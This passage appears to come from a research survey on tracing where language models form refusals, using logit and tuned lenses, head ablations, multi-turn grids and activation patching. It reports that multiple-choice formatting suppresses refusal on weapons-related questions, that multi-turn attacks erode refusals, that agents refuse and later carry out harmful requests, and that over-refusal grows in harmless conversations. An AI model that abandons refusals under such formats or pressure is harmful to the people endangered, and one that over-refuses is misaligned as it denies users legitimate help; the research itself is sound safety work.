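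All 17 examples are also refusals with the same standard opening. Comparing them with prompts the model answered would show whether "sorry" begins to rise at earlier layers only when the model is going to refuse.

### Refusals and answer letters on the same questions

Epifantsev and colleagues compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the questions in WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. To make the open-ended version, they removed the four answer options and reworded the 830 of 3,668 questions that depended on them. They traced both versions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B at the last prompt position, using a separate tuned lens for each format.

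On open-ended questions, the probability of "I" in Llama began to rise around layer 11 and kept rising until about layer 25. It rose further on questions that the model refused in most samples than on questions it never refused. In Qwen, "I" and "As" rose between layers 16 and 35. (The previous section explains how the researchers validated these tokens.)

On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, while the probability of refusal tokens stayed near zero throughout. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter followed the same curve for questions the model mostly refused in open-ended form as for questions it never refused, and accuracy was about the same on both groups. A good multiple-choice score therefore doesn't show whether the model would refuse to explain the answer.

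The researchers conclude that the multiple-choice format suppresses refusal because a fast process that selects a letter gets ahead of a slower one that builds a refusal. The separate lenses affect some parts of this argument more than others.

The letter curves are fairly reliable. Training a lens on multiple-choice prompts can teach it to expect a letter next, but a constant offset can't depend on which letter is correct. If the answers are evenly spread, the offset would give each letter a probability of about 0.25. For the correct letter to rise well above the others, the layer must contain information about the question, provided that the lens hasn't memorized its training questions. Averaging over many questions can't create a sudden jump, so the steep rise means that the model must settle on a letter within the same few layers for most questions.

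The flat refusal curve is weaker evidence, except at the last layer, because the multiple-choice lens was trained on almost no refusals. The section on training a tuned lens discusses this problem.

The gap between refused and answered questions in the open-ended format was measured with a single lens, so both groups share the same offset. The lens could still have learned that some subjects lead to more refusals. Separate plots for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity show the same gradual rise, so differences between the three subjects can't be the only cause. Differences between topics within a subject could still contribute.

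In a second measurement, made without a lens, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between each question's state and the refusal direction at layer 11 of Llama, where refused and answered prompts differ most clearly. For questions that the model mostly refused, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended format and about 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice format. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and a set of clearly harmful ones about 0.34.

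The list of options could also lower cosine similarity by making the state grow in unrelated directions. To explain the whole drop, this growth would have to make the multiple-choice states about three times as long as the open-ended ones, which seems unlikely at the same layer but is easy to check. The measurement was also taken at the marker that closes the user's turn, four tokens before the position where the lens was applied. It therefore supports a weaker refusal signal in multiple-choice prompts, but doesn't establish a precise order of events at the last position. In Qwen, the similarities were close to zero in both formats and the groups had only 40 and 27 questions, so the researchers treat that result as suggestive.

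### Removing the heads that favour a letter

To test whether selecting a letter holds back refusal, Epifantsev and colleagues removed attention heads that favour answer letters. They gave each head $j$ the score

$$g_j = \operatorname{mean}_x \sum_{y \in \{A,B,C,D\}} w_y \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(o_j(x)\big),$$

where $o_j(x)$ is what the head adds to the residual stream on question $x$. They then removed the ten highest-scoring heads in Llama and measured the effect on new questions that the model mostly refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and that of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing, so the effect depends on which heads are missing.

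The effect is small, however, and there are several reasons for caution:

- The heads lie at about layers 24 to 31, well after the letter takes the lead at layers 15 to 18. The experiment tests heads that strengthen the letter late in the model. It does not test the layers where the choice forms.
- The score normalizes each head's output separately, so a head that writes a very short vector can rank as high as one that writes a long vector in the same direction.
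- The result is a probability for "I", and the researchers validated that token only on open-ended answers. In a multiple-choice test, "I" could also begin "I think the answer is B". Generating the replies would settle this.
- The effect did not appear in Qwen3-8B. Nor did it appear in Llama when the system prompt told the model to output only a letter, although the study's standard multiple-choice prompt contains exactly that instruction.

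Another experiment in the same study shows that the instruction to reply with a letter only causes most of the difference between the formats. The researchers gave Llama the question with its four options but no instruction, then added a sentence saying that the question was multiple choice, and then added the instruction. On 154 questions, "I" had a probability of about 0.5 with the options alone and 0.34 to 0.52 with the extra sentence. With the instruction, the probability of "I" fell to about 0.05 and that of the correct letter rose to about 0.75. Results were similar with three different wordings and with the instruction in either the system prompt or the user's message.

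The options themselves therefore do little to prevent refusal. With the instruction in place and no heads removed, "I" already had a probability of about 0.05 in this experiment, the same level that the head ablation produced. Rewording the prompt can evidently move this probability as much as removing ten heads.

The refusal token's near-zero probability also has a simpler explanation. If a model follows an instruction to output only an answer letter, all other openings should disappear, including "The" as well as "I", whether or not refusal was involved. Adding a fifth option, "E) I decline to answer", would help separate the two explanations. If Llama chose E on the questions it usually refuses, its tendency to refuse would still be active and the instruction would only have blocked the usual words. If it kept giving the correct answer, that would be better evidence that the instruction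 suppresses refusal itself.

### Which layers write the refusal

Weng and colleagues measured how much each attention and MLP part changes the logit-lens refusal margin. For each part, they subtracted the average change on harmless requests from the average change on harmful ones. If an MLP raises the margin by 2.0 on harmful requests and 1.5 on harmless ones, the result is 0.5. The subtraction removes any boost that a layer gives refusal words regardless of the request, but it doesn't correct the logit lens's poor sensitivity in early layers.

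The researchers applied the method to 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the chat models, the last quarter of the network supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive contributions, compared with 23% in the base models. The result holds across different choices of words. They tried four sets of refusal and compliance tokens on three chat models, including sets derived from the models' own replies. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the largest single MLP contribution came from the last layer.

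The location of the MLPs' contribution depends on the chat template. The researchers repeated the test on six pairs with a plain text prompt ending in "Assistant response:". The MLPs' total contribution was still larger in every chat model than in its base version, but the last quarter of the layers supplied 79% of the positive contributions in Qwen2.5-7B, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B and only 15% in Gemma-4-12B. In four of the six pairs, the last quarter's share was lower in the chat model than in the base model. A claim that refusal forms late in a given model therefore applies to a particular prompt format.

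Late layers also stand out in mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and several Indian languages. Refused and answered requests differed along a direction for harm mainly in the middle layers, most strongly at layer 9. The overall difference between their states kept growing, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer, though part of that growth may only reflect the unusually long states at layer 18. When the model was replying in an Indian language, the logit lens showed English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9, about halfway through the model, which is also where the emotional words appeared in Llama-2.

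To find which components produced the refusal, Kompella and Mahajan combined direct logit attribution with a gradient-based estimate. With both methods, they traced the refusal to the experts in the last layer and found that attention in the same layer opposed it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gradient method again showed the strongest push toward refusal in the last layer. The strongest opposition came from attention at layer 40, which direct logit attribution had missed almost entirely. A trace of the combined state shows only the net effect of such opposing contributions.

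### The layers side by side

Depth in the table is the share of layers completed. Layer numbers that start at 0 need one added before dividing, so block 22 of 28 is 23/28, or 82%. Epifantsev and colleagues number layers from 1 in their formulas, but if their plots start at 0, their percentages would be about 3 points higher.

| Study and model | Readout | What happens in these layers | Layers | Depth |
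|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Logit lens, last prompt position | Emotional words appear | 16–24 | 53–78% |
| Howard and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Logit lens, after "I'm" | "Sorry" first ranks first | 22–23 | 82–86% |
| Rana, Qwen2.5-7B | Logit lens, last prompt position | An ordinary one-word answer rises | 22–27 | 82–100% |
| Epifantsev and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Tuned lens, last prompt position | "I" rises, open-ended | 11–25 | 34–78% |
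| Same study and model | Same | The correct letter rises, multiple choice | 15–18 | 47–56% |
| Epifantsev and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Tuned lens, last prompt position | "I" or "As" rises, open-ended | 16–35 | 44–97% |
| Same study and model | Same | The correct letter rises, multiple choice | 22–25 | 61–69% |
| Weng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Change in logit-lens margin, start of assistant's turn | MLPs favour refusal more on harmful requests | 14–18 | 47–59% |
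| Weng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Same | Same | 14–25 | 54–93% |
| Weng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Same | Same | 21–23 | 61–67% |

Some of the differences come from the models. Qwen3-8B is later than Llama-3.1-8B in every comparison, by 10 points of depth for the start of the refusal rise and 14 points for the choice of letter. Since choosing a letter has nothing to do with refusing, Qwen probably forms its next word later in general. Weng and colleagues also find a 14-point gap between the two models using the plain lens and word lists, so the gap is unlikely to come only from how the tuned lenses were trained.

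Even within a single model, the layers reported depend heavily on the rule for choosing them. In Qwen2.5-7B, MLPs begin to favour refusal on harmful requests at layer 14, eight layers before "sorry" first becomes the top-ranked word. These results are compatible because the margin favouring refusal can rise long before any one refusal word ranks first. Weng and colleagues accept a layer if the difference between harmful and harmless requests is reliably above zero, which is a much easier test to pass. They then report only the first suitable run of layers that extends beyond those where attention best separates the two kinds of request, so the windows for Llama and Qwen3-8B end well before the late layers that contribute most. Epifantsev and colleagues give no numerical rule for where a rise starts or ends, so another reader of the same curves might choose somewhat different layers.

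Token choice and training can also shift the layer where refusal starts to appear. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" starts to rise at layer 11, three layers before the first window from Weng and colleagues. The tuned lens may be predicting refusal early from the topic of a question, or it may be detecting a preference for refusal that the logit lens misses. Running both lenses on the same questions and tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

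The token position being read has a similar effect. When Qwen3-8B runs without reasoning, its template still inserts an empty reasoning block after the start of the assistant's turn. Weng and colleagues measured their windows before that block, where the next token is not yet the first word of the reply. They also measured the position after the block, where the difference in refusal margin that the MLPs add, summed over all layers, was 11.5 logits higher. Two researchers who both say they read "the start of the answer" could therefore get very different traces.

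Despite these differences, the studies found roughly the same order. Simple classifiers can separate harmful from harmless requests within the first few layers. Refusal words or related emotional words become readable later, usually from the middle of the model onward, and specific openings such as "sorry" rank highest later still. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that refusal words also appear late in a safety-trained model. After harmful fine-tuning, affirmative and code-related words appeared in those layers instead.

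The last layers seem to matter especially for wording. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the probe direction that gave versions of "as" came from layer 28 of Qwen3-1.7B, while a layer 18 direction for answer correctness gave no comparable pattern. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In Gemma-2-9B, removing a component related to harmful content at layer 31 of 42 changed some refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". A trace that follows only "I" would show this as a large drop in refusal, even though the model still objected to the request.

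A token that leads in the middle layers may also lose that lead before the output. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to count letters in words. The models often represented the correct count in their early and middle layers, but components in the last two layers lowered its score, and the models gave a wrong answer. Counting letters is very different from refusing a request, but the result is a reason to trace refusal through to the last layer.

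Experiments that change the model tend to place refusal in earlier layers than the lenses do. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training; the weights that transferred refusal best were mainly in middle-layer MLPs. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing harmful content from a Llama model's internal state reduced refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16. In an OLMo model, the removal still had an effect at layer 16. If the Llama result also holds for the WMDP questions, the refusal was already hard to reverse by layer 16, and much of the rise in "I" up to layer 25 reflects the model putting the refusal into words.

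## Following the decision through a response and a conversation

Published traces of refusal mostly cover one request, read at the last position before the reply. But some replies start out helpful and then decline, reasoning models write many sentences before they answer, and in a conversation the model responds at every turn. Tracing refusal in these cases requires readings at many positions.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to trace refusal over several turns with a logit lens or a tuned lens. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), for example, examines six models only at the last prompt position and leaves multi-turn refusals to future work. The procedure below for conversations is therefore extrapolated from single-prompt traces, behavioural experiments, and a few internal measurements that used other methods or looked at other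 questions.

### The layer-by-position grid

Extending a layer trajectory across token positions gives a grid with one row per layer and one column per position. Each cell holds the refusal margin $m_{\ell,t}$, calculated from the logits for layer $\ell$ at position $t$. Each column is a layer trajectory, and each row shows how the margin at one layer changes across the text. Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of display for the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It shows the top-ranked token in every cell and a heatmap of the rank of any word the user selects.

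Because attention reaches only backward, one run over a finished transcript reproduces the states that the model had while it was writing, apart from rounding, as long as the tokens are the same. For a conversation, the steps are:

1. **Replay the exact tokens.** It is safest to save the token IDs, because converting saved text back into tokens can split it differently. Some chat templates, including Qwen3's, delete the reasoning of earlier turns, so the prompt for turn 3 doesn't simply continue the transcript of turn 2. Each turn then needs its own run with the prompt that the model received at the time.
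2. **Choose positions by their role.** Useful ones are the last token of each user message, every template token between that message and the reply, the first five or so response tokens, and the end of each sentence. A label such as "turn 2, end of user message" allows comparison between conversations of different lengths, which "token 412" does not.
3. **Run the last-layer check at every position.**
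4. **Read harmless conversations at the same positions.** The default margin depends on the position as well as the layer.
5. **Change one earlier turn and read again.** The final user message stays the same, so the difference

$$\Delta_{\ell,t} = m_{\ell,t}(\text{original}) - m_{\ell,t}(\text{changed})$$

measures what the changed turn contributed at that layer and position.

The more cells a grid has, the more likely some are to look like refusal by chance. Fifteen positions per turn, three turns and 24 layers make 1,080 cells. If a rule gives a false alarm in 1% of cells on harmless conversations, an average of about 11 cells per grid will look like refusal. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the important cells in advance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which looks for signs that a model recognizes a test, reads a Jacobian lens at 11 points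 across the input, reasoning and output. It averages over a range of layers taken from earlier work, so the researchers could not pick the layers that best fit their own labels.

### Why a mid-sentence reading mostly shows the next word

At every position, the late layers mostly show which word fits next. Take the refusal "I can't help with that. You can call a locksmith." After "I", refusal words probably lead. After "can't", the next word should be a verb, so the margin compares two lists of improbable words. At the end of the first sentence, the margin may favour compliance because Park and colleagues' compliance list includes "You can", even though the response is still a refusal.

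In their measurements, the margin depended strongly on token position. They calculated it at every token of the reply from the model's output, which corresponds to the last row of a lens grid. For Llama-3.1-8B under the multi-turn attack discussed earlier, the average margin over the reply was 1.42 on harmful requests and −1.25 on harmless ones in the same format. Both were higher than at the last prompt position, and the gap between them was smaller, at 2.67 logits compared with 4.93. In another attack format, the margin on harmless requests rose from −4.29 at the last prompt position to an average of 0.53 over the reply, which would count as refusal under a rule that only requires a positive margin.

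Logit lens readings inside a user's message also mostly show predictions of the next word. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. While a user asked about renewable energy sources and "their pros and cons", the intermediate layers predicted the user's next words. After "their", the lens gave "own" and "pro". The last layers predicted the model's own output, which was mostly silence. A text-only chat model has no such output during the user's turn, so applying the logit lens partway through a request is likely to show how the request might continue.

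The end of a sentence is a better place to read because the next word starts a new thought, though that word may be "If" or "However", which are on neither list. One solution, as in *Any-Depth Alignment*, is to copy the transcript up to the end of a sentence and append the template tokens that open an assistant's turn. A refusal margin at the last inserted token would be comparable across sentences, but it would show how the model might begin a new reply rather than how it will continue the current one.

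### Replies that begin by complying and then decline

Howard and colleagues examined the 31 of 8,512 refusals that open as if the model were going to help. They found these by having two Claude models label the 766 greedy refusals that their detector missed in at least one run. Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma-4-E2B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 30 of the 31.

The refusal began a median of 22 tokens into the reply, and within 64 tokens in 30 of the 31 cases. In 29 cases it came before any of the requested content. Gemma often offers help within safety guidelines and then starts a new sentence with "I cannot create content". These replies are mostly refusals with a polite opening. The count may miss some late refusals because the researchers limited replies to 128 tokens.

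A trace at the last prompt position can be misleading about such a reply in two ways. If it tracks the token "I" as a sign of refusal, the curve will rise because the reply starts with "I can help", so the trace will correctly indicate a refusal but for the wrong reason. If it compares refusal and compliance phrases, the offer of help may make the reply look like compliance. The grid adds a more informative position, the "I" that begins the declining sentence. Comparing "cannot" with "can" at that position directly tests whether the model is about to decline.

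It is less clear whether the model's state before the reply already contains the coming refusal. The linear probe that Howard and colleagues trained at the last prompt position recovered only 5 of the 31 prompts. But its confidence threshold was strict, and they used no upper threshold for Llama, which wrote six of these replies. Tracing the same prompts with a lens, alongside Gemma refusals that begin with "I cannot", would show whether the two groups' states differ before the first word.

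### How much the first few tokens add

Park and colleagues also tested how well the margin predicts whether an attack will succeed. They used 720 replies from four models under three kinds of attack. In 40.0% of the failed attacks, the margin favoured compliance at the last prompt position but refusal on average over the reply. Only 7.7% of the successful attacks showed this reversal. The published AUCs allow a comparison of readings taken before and during the reply:

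| Reading | All 720 replies together | Average over the 12 combinations of model and attack |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the last prompt position | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Average margin over the first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| First token at which refusal leads | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Average margin over the whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Refusal keywords in the reply | 0.748 | 0.702 |

The first five tokens scored 0.091 higher than the last prompt position when all replies were pooled, but only 0.012 higher within a single model and attack. Much of the pooled advantage must therefore come from differences between models and attacks. The averages in the last column are also uncertain, because three of the 12 combinations had five or fewer successful attacks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first five tokens scored between 0.520 and 0.627, barely better than chance. Park and colleagues attribute the model's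 poor fit to their fixed English word lists.

Readings during a reply are also harder to interpret because the model's own words become part of its input. In Llama, changes in the margin came one token before the corresponding changes along the refusal direction in the middle layer. We would expect this if the model writes a refusing word and its internal state then changes in response. A strong refusal signal at the tenth token may therefore result from the text "I cannot help" and reveal little about what led the model to write it. Only the first response token is predicted without any of the reply as input.

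### Refusal during written reasoning

Reasoning models can decide to refuse long after the last prompt position. To find out how much the outcome depends on the reasoning, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave 1,946 prompts to four open-weight reasoning models. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per prompt and five answers for each piece. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. The scores varied less among answers that followed the same reasoning than among all answers to the same prompt, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome.

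They then cut the reasoning after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from each cut. If all ten continuations end the same way, the text up to the cut has effectively fixed the outcome. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this often happened after the first sentence. On one prompt, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same two sentences gave 1.00 and 0.13 in a second model trained on the same teacher's outputs. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, the outcomes converged more gradually.

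These results show that the opening sentence can determine the outcome, but not how often it does. For this part of the study, the researchers used 32 prompts per model, drawn from those where different reasoning led to opposite answers. On many other prompts, the model refused every time, whatever its reasoning.

A model's internal states at the end of each reasoning sentence also predict whether its answer will be safe. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained a linear probe on these states, taken from the last layer. They labeled each state by cutting the reasoning at that sentence, having the model answer immediately, and grading the answer as safe or unsafe. On one benchmark with the model s1.1-7B, the probe reached an F1 score of 69.1, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning text and 27.0 for guessing at the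 base rate. F1 combines the share of safe answers that a method finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are right. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict the safety of answers that came up to 50 sentences later.

The probe's advantage was smaller on other models, and a last-layer probe can't show at which layer the information appears. Sentence ends are still sensible positions for a grid, but a refusal word list would work poorly there because the next sentence of the reasoning may begin with "But" or "So" whether the model eventually refuses or complies. Chan and colleagues' labelling method suggests a better approach, which is to copy the transcript up to the end of each sentence, add the model's usual end-of-reasoning marker, and apply the lens where the visible answer would begin. Nobody seems to have tried this with refusal words, and the result would describe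 a model that had to stop reasoning early.

### Danger words while the user is still explaining

A Jacobian lens applied to a user's message can show more than the next word. In the overdose example mentioned earlier, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a message from someone whose pain had gone after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. The dose was 1,000 mg, which is normal, in one version and 8,000 mg in the other. They read the lens at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything. The top words included "safe" and "safely" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose.

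The base model, which had no chat training, gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, although its eventual answer was similar. As the models read nine user messages that mentioned a bereavement, words such as "sorry" and "grief" also ranked higher in the chat model than in the base model. Chat training therefore seems to move some of the assistant's reaction into the user's turn.

The two doses make a good controlled comparison because the messages differ only in a number. But the reaction is concern for the user, and the model can warn about an overdose and still answer. In another experiment, the researchers started Sonnet 4.5's reply with a choice that went against its stated preference. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the choice. A danger word or an objection in the grid should therefore count as evidence that the model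 recognized a problem, and the reader has to check the reply to see whether it refused.

Gurnee and colleagues also read the lens at the start of the assistant's turns in 12 long conversations in which the assistant gradually drifted from Claude's usual character. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high there, though "disclaimer" never appeared in the transcripts. This is the closest published example of using a lens to track a model's assessment over several turns, but it concerned role-play rather than refusal.

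### How an earlier refusal affects later turns

At the last prompt position of turn 3, attention can draw on everything in turns 1 and 2, including the model's own replies, so an earlier refusal can affect the lens reading there. Attention may copy the refusal's wording, which raises "I" only because the previous reply began with "I". It may also carry forward information that the model treated the topic as unacceptable. Both effects would raise the refusal margin. But the new request may also seem mild compared with the refused one, which would lower the margin, so the direction of the shift is hard to predict.

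In experiments on behaviour, the direction depends on the model. Jordan asked nine commercial models for a negative opinion about a class of real institutions, using 60 questions and ten conversations per question in each condition. The question either stood alone or followed an earlier exchange. These are the percentages of conversations in which five of the models complied:

| Model | Asked directly | After answering a factual question on the topic | After refusing a larger version of the request |
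|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Opus 5 complied more than twice as often after a refusal, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped complying. An ordinary factual exchange lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol complied about as often after a refusal as after a factual question. Without the factual exchange as a comparison, a researcher might attribute to the refusal an effect that any earlier exchange would have had.

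Jordan included a fourth condition in which the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. All nine models complied less after this refusal than after refusing the larger version of the same request, so compliance also depends on how the two requests are related. The increase for Opus 5 also depends on what the user asks for. In a separate test using public benchmark requests, many of which ask for usable material such as instructions or code, no model complied significantly more after a refusal, and Opus 5's rate fell by 13.3 points.

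Jordan's four conditions are a good model for step 5 of the grid procedure. To isolate the effect of an earlier refusal, one can also keep the earlier user message and change only the reply. This is easy with borderline prompts, because sampling can produce both a refusal and an answer in the model's own words. Another version, where the earlier reply begins with "I" but answers the question, would show whether the margin rises only because the model copies an opening word.

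An early refusal often doesn't last through a longer conversation. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, measures how often a model refuses a harmful request and later carries it out. The rate was at most 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all replies were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were by the eleventh level of the conversation. A classifier rated the simulated users' later messages as safer, but the models' replies did not become safer again. This suggests that the earlier turns affected the replies, though the paper notes that a message that looks safe can still serve a harmful aim.

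Refusals can also become more frequent in harmless conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, in which refusal rates rose as the conversation went on. The researchers attribute this to small deviations that accumulate in the replies. But the models received the scenario only in the first turn, and after that their input contained at most their four latest replies and the current prompt. The later refusals may therefore partly reflect missing context. A lens comparison would have to include the complete history to avoid the same ambiguity.

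### Internal measurements over several turns

A few studies have measured refusal or related decisions inside a model after more than one turn. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes a model's activations only when the model seems likely to refuse. The method measures the cosine similarity between the last template token's state and a refusal direction at every layer, then averages the results. The direction was computed from harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered. The average was positive for 93.0% of harmful single-turn requests and 89.5% of harmful two-turn requests, so a direction found on single prompts still worked after one earlier exchange. But an average over layers can't show where the signal first appears or whether later layers reverse it.

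Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that models' internal states moved steadily away from refusal-related representations as adversarial conversations progressed. They also observed that explicit refusals earlier in a conversation could reinforce later ones.

A model may also keep an earlier conclusion internally after it stops acting on it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) applies the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to agents that give up their own answer when other agents disagree. It measures how often words for the agent's original premise reach the top 100 at the last prompt position, across a range of layers fixed in advance, and compares this with the rate for words for a control. Agents that gave in still represented their original premise. If refusal works similarly, a low refusal margin at turn 3 would not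 prove that the model has lost the concern it represented at turn 2.

### A three-turn case in a 24-layer model

Suppose a user asks a model how door locks work, then how locksmiths open a lock without the key, and finally how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away. The model answers the first two questions and refuses the third. These are invented refusal margins at the last prompt position of each turn:

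| Layer | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −2.5 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −4.1 |
| Turn 2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −2.6 |
| Turn 3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

The margin at turn 1 is negative at every layer, including those not in the table, so the chosen refusal words never outscored the chosen compliance words at this position, and there is no commitment to refuse. This doesn't show that the model committed to answering at layer 1, because the early layers may favour compliance words on any prompt. The trace covers only words that could open a reply, so it also can't rule out that the model noticed something sensitive about the topic.

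At turn 2 the margin is positive from layer 14 to layer 18 and negative from layer 19 on, so refusal words led temporarily and the final state favoured compliance. This is not enough to show that the model first decided to refuse and then changed its mind. The lead might be normal for those layers, or a tuned lens might have predicted refusal from words such as "lock" and "without the key". Matched harmless questions and a logit lens on the same states would help rule out these explanations.

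If refusal still leads in the middle layers after both checks, it is reasonable to say that those layers favoured refusal and that something later reversed it. Layer 19 seems the first place to look, because the margin drops from 0.3 at layer 18 to −0.6 there. Part of that drop could come from a change in the length of the state, so the margins should be recomputed with a fixed divisor before the drop is attributed to layer 19.

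At turn 3 the model refuses, and the margin is positive from layer 16 through the last layer. The commitment layer is 16 if the rule requires a positive margin, or 20 if it requires a margin of at least 2. Both rules identify the layer where refusal words take a lasting lead, but the outcome may become hard to change at a different layer. Using only the first positive layer would make refusal appear to start earlier in turn 2 (layer 14), when the model answered, than in turn 3 (layer 16), when it refused.

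None of these readings shows whether the earlier turns influenced the refusal, because the request changed along with the history. That requires the same third question after different histories:

| History before the third question | Margin at layer 24 | Positive from layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 3.4 | 16 |
| Turn 2 replaced by an unrelated question and answer | 2.9 | 17 |
| Turn 2 unchanged, but the model's reply is a refusal | 4.4 | 14 |
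| No history | 4.6 | 14 |

The model would refuse the third question in all four versions, so the conversation did not cause the refusal. It did reduce the margin in favor of refusing, from 4.6 logits without any history to 3.4. The content of turn 2 contributed little, since replacing it with an unrelated exchange of the same length lowered the margin by only another 0.5. If the model had refused at turn 2 instead of answering as it did, the margin would have been 1.0 higher, though some of this increase could come from copying "I can't". In a model that reacts like Opus 5 in Jordan's experiment, a refusal at turn 2 might lower the margin instead.

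A difference of 0.5 logits in a single conversation could easily depend on which unrelated question the researcher picked. Establishing such an effect takes several replacement questions and many conversations. The turns of one conversation also share most of their text, so the researcher should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole conversations rather than individual turns.

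## Testing whether the layer found causes the refusal

A lens trace shows the layer at which refusal words become readable. To find out whether that layer causes the refusal, a researcher has to change the model's internal state there and see whether the reply changes. In some published experiments, such changes worked best when made several layers before the refusal had fully formed.

### Why a reading is only a correlation

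An early layer can determine that a model will refuse long before the logit lens shows a refusal word. For example, a model might have three layers, three coordinates and gains of 1. Its unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0) for "Sorry" and (−1, 0, 0) for "Sure", so the third coordinate gives neither word an advantage. Layer 1 sets that coordinate to 3 on harmful requests and to −3 on harmless ones. Layer 3 adds it to the first coordinate, which is 0 until then. The two words therefore have equal logits after layers 1 and 2 on every request, and the logit lens identifies layer 3 as the commitment layer. But reversing the sign of the third coordinate after layer 1 would turn every refusal into an answer.

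A tuned lens could learn to read the third coordinate and would then show the refusal at layer 1. It would show the same thing if layer 3 instead used a different coordinate that happened to match the third.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to explain what each kind of evidence supports. Decoding refusal from a layer doesn't show that the layer computes it, because an earlier concept could affect both the activations and the reply. Changing the activations supports the stronger claim that intervening at this layer alters refusals under the tested conditions. Even then, the model may have other mechanisms for refusing, and the result may not hold for new jailbreaks.

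### Swapping activations between matched prompts

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state on one prompt with the corresponding part from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the general method, which works as follows for refusal:

1. Choose two prompts that differ as little as possible, one that the model refuses and one that it answers.
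2. Run the refused prompt and store its states.
3. Run the answered prompt, but replace its state at one layer and position with the stored one.
4. Let the later layers run normally, then record the refusal margin and the reply.
5. Repeat this at other layers and positions, then swap in the opposite direction.

The effect at layer $\ell$ is

$$E_\ell = \frac{m_\ell^{\text{patched}} - m^{\text{answered}}}{m^{\text{refused}} - m^{\text{answered}}},$$

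where each $m$ is a refusal margin at the model's output. A value of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and a value of 1 means that it transferred the whole difference.

In the invented 24-layer model from the previous section, the question about entering a neighbour's house had a final margin of 3.4 and a commitment layer of 16. Suppose that a matched question about entering one's own house has a margin of −3.6. Swapping the state at the last prompt position might give these results:

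| Layer | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens margin, refused prompt | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Output margin after the swap | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Effect | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

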